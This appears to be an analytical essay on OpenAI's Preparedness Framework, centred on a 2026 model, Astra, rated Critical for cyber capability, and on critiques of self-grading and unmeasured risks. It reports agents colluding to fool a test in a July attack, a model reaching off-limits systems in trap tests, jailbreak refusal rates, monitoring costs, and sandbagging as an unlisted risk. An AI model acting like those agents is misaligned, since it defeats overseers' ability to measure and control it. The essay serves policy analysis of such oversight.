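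OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, between June and August. Astra did much better than Sol on this test while using far less text, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found new flaws in a well-defended browser and took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

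This is strong evidence of ability, but it doesn't obviously meet the definition, which refers to flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems. The results OpenAI described in detail concern browser software and one operating system. The framework allows a judgement on all the available evidence, and OpenAI seems to have used that freedom to be cautious. AISI later found that Astra could break into the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, which supports the decision.

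OpenAI's response followed the framework less closely. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as future work, and two weeks later OpenAI rated Astra using the 2025 definition. OpenAI also did not halt all development. It paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, continued smaller runs under stricter controls, and restarted a large run on 28 August, once new requirements were in place. One can read those requirements as the Critical standard the framework called for, but OpenAI was setting them while it was developing the model.

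The safeguards were still substantial. In tests with prompts designed to bypass its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. Other filters might still catch the requests that the models failed to refuse. OpenAI also built traps from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the test behind the July attack. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach off-limits systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors.

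OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes further changes. Models now need a safety review before internal use and another before release, and OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when the model needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards.

### The four criteria inside the thresholds

The "net new" test resembles recency, but it applies to outcomes rather than to techniques or models. OpenAI compares the outcome with what was possible using the tools of about 2021, so a risk still counts as new even when several companies have models that create it. OpenAI may, however, relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the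 other developer.

The self-improvement category involves both generality and agency. A mid-career engineer writes code, designs experiments, finds errors and handles unforeseen problems, so a model with the same effect needs considerable breadth and some generality. Full automation also requires the ability to pursue a research goal with little direction. The Critical level for cybersecurity depends on agency too, since a model can reach it by acting without human intervention or by planning an attack from a broad goal.

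Under OpenAI's framework, these properties count only as part of a route to harm. A very autonomous Go program, for example, would not come near any threshold. But autonomy can matter even when it isn't part of a threshold. If a model is High in any tracked area and also shows long-range autonomy, OpenAI requires a report on the safeguards against the model itself causing harm. The human-level objection has less force against these thresholds, because a model that is poor at unrelated tasks can cross most of them. It applies more to Cremer and Whittlestone's map, whose target was an average adult's performance.

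### Unlisted harms and self-grading

The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework covers only risks that are specific, named and measurable. The "measurable" requirement is the most troubling, since a harm can be very large and still be hard to measure. For example, a model that deliberately underperforms on tests could make every other measurement unreliable, yet the framework sets no High or Critical threshold for this behavior.

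OpenAI can reply that it reviews its categories periodically and uses the research list for risks that aren't ready for a threshold. A company also can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold it can't measure. Because the framework named a cyber threshold in advance, OpenAI had a reason to hold back parts of Astra as soon as the evidence appeared. If it had only promised to watch for anything dangerous, it could more easily have argued that the promise didn't apply.

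The July attack shows the limits of this reply. OpenAI had anticipated hacking, but its categories did not mention agents that organise one another to fool a test. The framework also mainly covered models that OpenAI planned to deploy, while most of the July agents ran on a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. In August it acknowledged that it needed to go beyond the existing framework.

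Developers also assess themselves. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders, top management can reject its advice, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and if suitable evaluators are available. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, calls the new structure more sensible than the old one but criticizes the document for not specifying how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. This leaves a lot to the company's judgement in deciding whether it has "sufficiently" reduced a risk.

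OpenAI can also change the framework's rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, while the new version of the framework allows the release of models rated High if they have safeguards. There is also a dispute over who does the grading. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI's reply that the team still exists.

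Astra is some evidence for self-grading, because OpenAI gave its own model the highest rating and delayed parts of its development. OpenAI's staff also had the model months before AISI published its result. But one case is weak evidence, especially because a rating for exceptional hacking ability also advertises the product. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments and charities pay for continuous evaluation outside the leading companies, with private test questions that developers can't train on.

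Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argue that governments should do much of this measuring themselves. They cite an American standards agency that tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found that accuracy differed between demographic groups. Regular monitoring could also detect harms that no company had listed, such as tools for attacking computers beginning to improve much faster than tools for defending them. But they expected governments to study products that anyone could buy, without privileged access to companies' internal work. Such monitoring would have missed the research model behind most of the July attack.
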